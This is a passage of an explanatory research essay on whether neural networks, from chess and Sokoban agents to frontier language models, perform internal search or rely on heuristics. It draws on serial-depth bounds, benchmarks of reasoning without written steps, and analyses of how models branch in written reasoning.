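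Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics was a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. But Vendrov thought the argument from reuse applied only to recurrent networks, which had gone out of fashion by 2022.

Others treat search as a matter of degree. They expect that as a network becomes more capable, its heuristics become less useful and it relies on search more often, perhaps eventually for everything. This view fits the chess and Sokoban networks better than either extreme, but neither network shows the predicted shift towards search. In the Sokoban agent, for example, the benefit of extra thinking time stopped growing after the first tenth of training.

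### How far each inference holds

The clean switch on modular addition depended on one exact rule that covers every case, and most of what a language model learns has no such rule. Variety may help, since the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on enough different regression problems kept the general method. But those problems all had the same form, and larger networks needed more of them before the general method lasted. When the training data covers a limited set of cases, extra capacity can make it easier to store a solution for each one. The same is likely for tasks with many exceptions, because a larger network can store more of them.

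Look-ahead is also weak evidence of search, because researchers haven't shown that either Leela's network or the Sokoban agent scores alternative plans against each other. They also didn't test whether either network can plan for a wide range of goals, an ability Wentworth's definition requires.

There is even less evidence that one process serves many tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme contribute little to question answering. The most widely shared method in the studies so far is the circuit that learns arbitrary labels from a prompt. It accepts a new labelling each time, which is a little like accepting a new goal, but it looks up an answer rather than searching for one.

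The last inference extends findings from models with at most 70 billion parameters (except Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is unknown) to frontier systems. The trends up to 70 billion are too uneven to extend with any confidence. For example, Gemma 3 27B uses the line break to prepare a rhyme, while Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Frontier models also get far more reinforcement learning than most of the models studied. But these uncertainties also make it hard to rule out a general search process. Planning for "a" or "an" was absent in the smallest Qwen3 models and reliable at 14 billion parameters, and search could similarly appear at a size that only the developers can inspect.

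### What fits into a single forward pass

A full search even a few moves ahead in chess would be too large for a forward pass. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking four half-moves ahead (two moves by each side) leads to 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. The Leela network in the original look-ahead study passes 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers from one layer to the next, so it couldn't keep even one number for each position.

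Internal search would have to be selective. If a network followed only the three most promising moves at each turn, it would reach 81 final positions instead of 810,000. But it would have to pick those three moves using heuristics, without searching. Because it could examine so few positions, it would depend on good heuristics more than a chess program that can examine millions.

A network can also take only a limited number of steps one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by counting simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add both pairs at once and then add the results. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of such operations that a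 model can run without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts, compared with 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B. So 27 times as many parameters raise the bound only about 2.6 times, and doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations. These figures count arithmetic, and a single step of reasoning may need hundreds of operations, so they don't translate into a number of moves or deductions. The true depth may also be lower than the bound.

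Theory gives a more general reason to expect trouble with long plans. Theorists have proved that a circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of simple operations, can reproduce one pass of a fixed-depth transformer. The circuit's depth stays constant as the input grows, or grows only logarithmically, depending on the assumptions. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no such shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to work out how far ahead a particular model can plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the theorems as a sign that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

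A shallow circuit can solve any problem by storing the answer to every possible input, although its size then grows exponentially. Real networks can do this partially. When a task needs more consecutive steps than a network has, extra width can't add steps, but it can hold more rules that are right for common cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth than models that use all their parameters for each token. Developers who scale up by adding experts may therefore be adding more room for knowledge and heuristics than for long internal searches.

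But recurrence can increase a model's opaque depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives the example of COCONUT, in which a language model feeds its final activations back in as input instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps would give it a thousand times the opaque depth of one forward pass.

According to Forkast, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from September 2026, uses recurrent depth. If so, Astra can take more steps without writing them out and can reuse one subroutine instead of relearning it in every layer, which weakens two of the objections to internal search. Small recurrent networks also learned general methods for searching graphs that ordinary transformers of the same size did not. Changing a model's design may therefore encourage internal search more than increasing its size, though it doesn't guarantee that the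 model will learn to search.

### What models solve without writing anything down

Making a model answer at once is one way to see how much it can do internally. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions that chain several facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" To answer, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt avoided facts that appear together in ordinary text, so that models couldn't have memorized the combination.

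| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at or near chance. The improvement can't be attributed to scale alone, because the models differ in many ways and Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and used a workaround, so there is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high.

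Both newer models did much better when the prompt ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-fact questions and 18% on three-fact questions. The filler can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, because its text is fixed in advance. It gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but doesn't let it perform more steps in sequence.

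The layers can chain more than the failure at four facts suggests. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-fact questions and more than 75% of the four-fact questions. Much of the difficulty must therefore be in recalling the facts.

A general procedure for chaining facts should work on any facts that a model can recall. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this by teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Their failure resembles that of the small transformer that needed a second copy of every fact it used in the second step. Greenblatt used only facts that models already knew, so the later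 scores don't show that newer models have overcome this problem.

GPT-6 Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning than any of these models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before Astra fails half the time under this condition. It puts that length between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for mathematics alone is 30 minutes. Astra improved markedly on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following long chains of look-ups and solving puzzles.

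The exact figure is uncertain, partly because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which makes the curve that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* fits to the results less reliable. Astra also has no setting that turns its reasoning off completely, so the estimate depends on how well the testers kept it from reasoning before it answered. Even so, a horizon of 15 minutes would be hard to explain if the model could only recall answers. It is weaker evidence of search, because a model can follow a long chain of look-ups without choosing between paths.

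Tests of this kind can easily overstate what a model does internally, because a model asked for only an answer may write some working anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) separates answers with working from answers without it in 29 open models. In one condition, the researchers asked for only the final answer. In another, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and, on most of the tests, stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. Which models appear to gain most from written reasoning depends on which of these conditions is used.

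### Search carried out in text

The limits of a single forward pass matter much less when a model can write before it answers. The model can write down a candidate, test it, reject it and try another, and each new token starts a fresh pass that can use all the earlier tokens. This is real search, and it can serve many tasks because the prompt sets the goal. But it isn't the unified search that the extrapolation predicts, because the candidates and their evaluations can be stored in the text, and each forward pass only has to produce a sensible next step.

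Written reasoning might reduce the pressure to search internally, since a model that can write down its candidates gains less from holding them all in its activations. But it might also increase that pressure if developers reward models for reaching answers in fewer tokens, because some of the work then has to move from the text into the forward pass. A model trained on its own successful reasoning also learns to predict where a long written search ends up, much as Leela's network learned to predict the results of a tree search. That training gave Leela some look-ahead and many heuristics, so we shouldn't assume that it would produce a complete search in a language model.

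Some reasoning models of 2025 explored carelessly in their written reasoning, even on plain graphs. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning of four more recent models on 80 competition mathematics problems. They represented each piece of reasoning as a tree, which gains a branch when the model makes a new attempt or returns to an earlier stage. The table gives each model's median tree and accuracy in this experiment.

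| Model | Greatest width | Depth | Passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 | 81.3% |

All four models went through about the same number of stages, but the most accurate one branched least. They also divided their effort similarly between analysis, planning, exploration and checking, so Astra didn't shorten its reasoning by skipping exploration altogether. It seems to find a productive path sooner.

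Astra could do that in at least two ways. It may have better heuristics for picking the right approach at the start, in which case it needs less search of any kind. Or it may explore alternatives inside the forward pass and write down only the one that works. Luo and colleagues have clear evidence that Astra leaves some steps unwritten. To check that 420,261 is 101 times 4,161, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out two partial products and added them, while Astra wrote the numbers and "yes". But doing arithmetic without writing it out doesn't show that Astra also compares plans that way, and we can't tell from the written text which of the two explanations is right. Luo and colleagues also caution that the text they analysed may differ from what the models compute.

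These uncertainties are about how frontier models solve problems, not how capable they are. The evaluation group METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Frontier systems now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades.

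We can't infer from such successes how a forward pass works, because the forward pass is only one part of the system. A model working on a proof may write thousands of words of reasoning, run programs, make many separate attempts and use a proof checker to discard the failures. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance of getting at least one correct proof in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The system has searched by generating candidates and testing them, even if no single forward pass compared two ideas.
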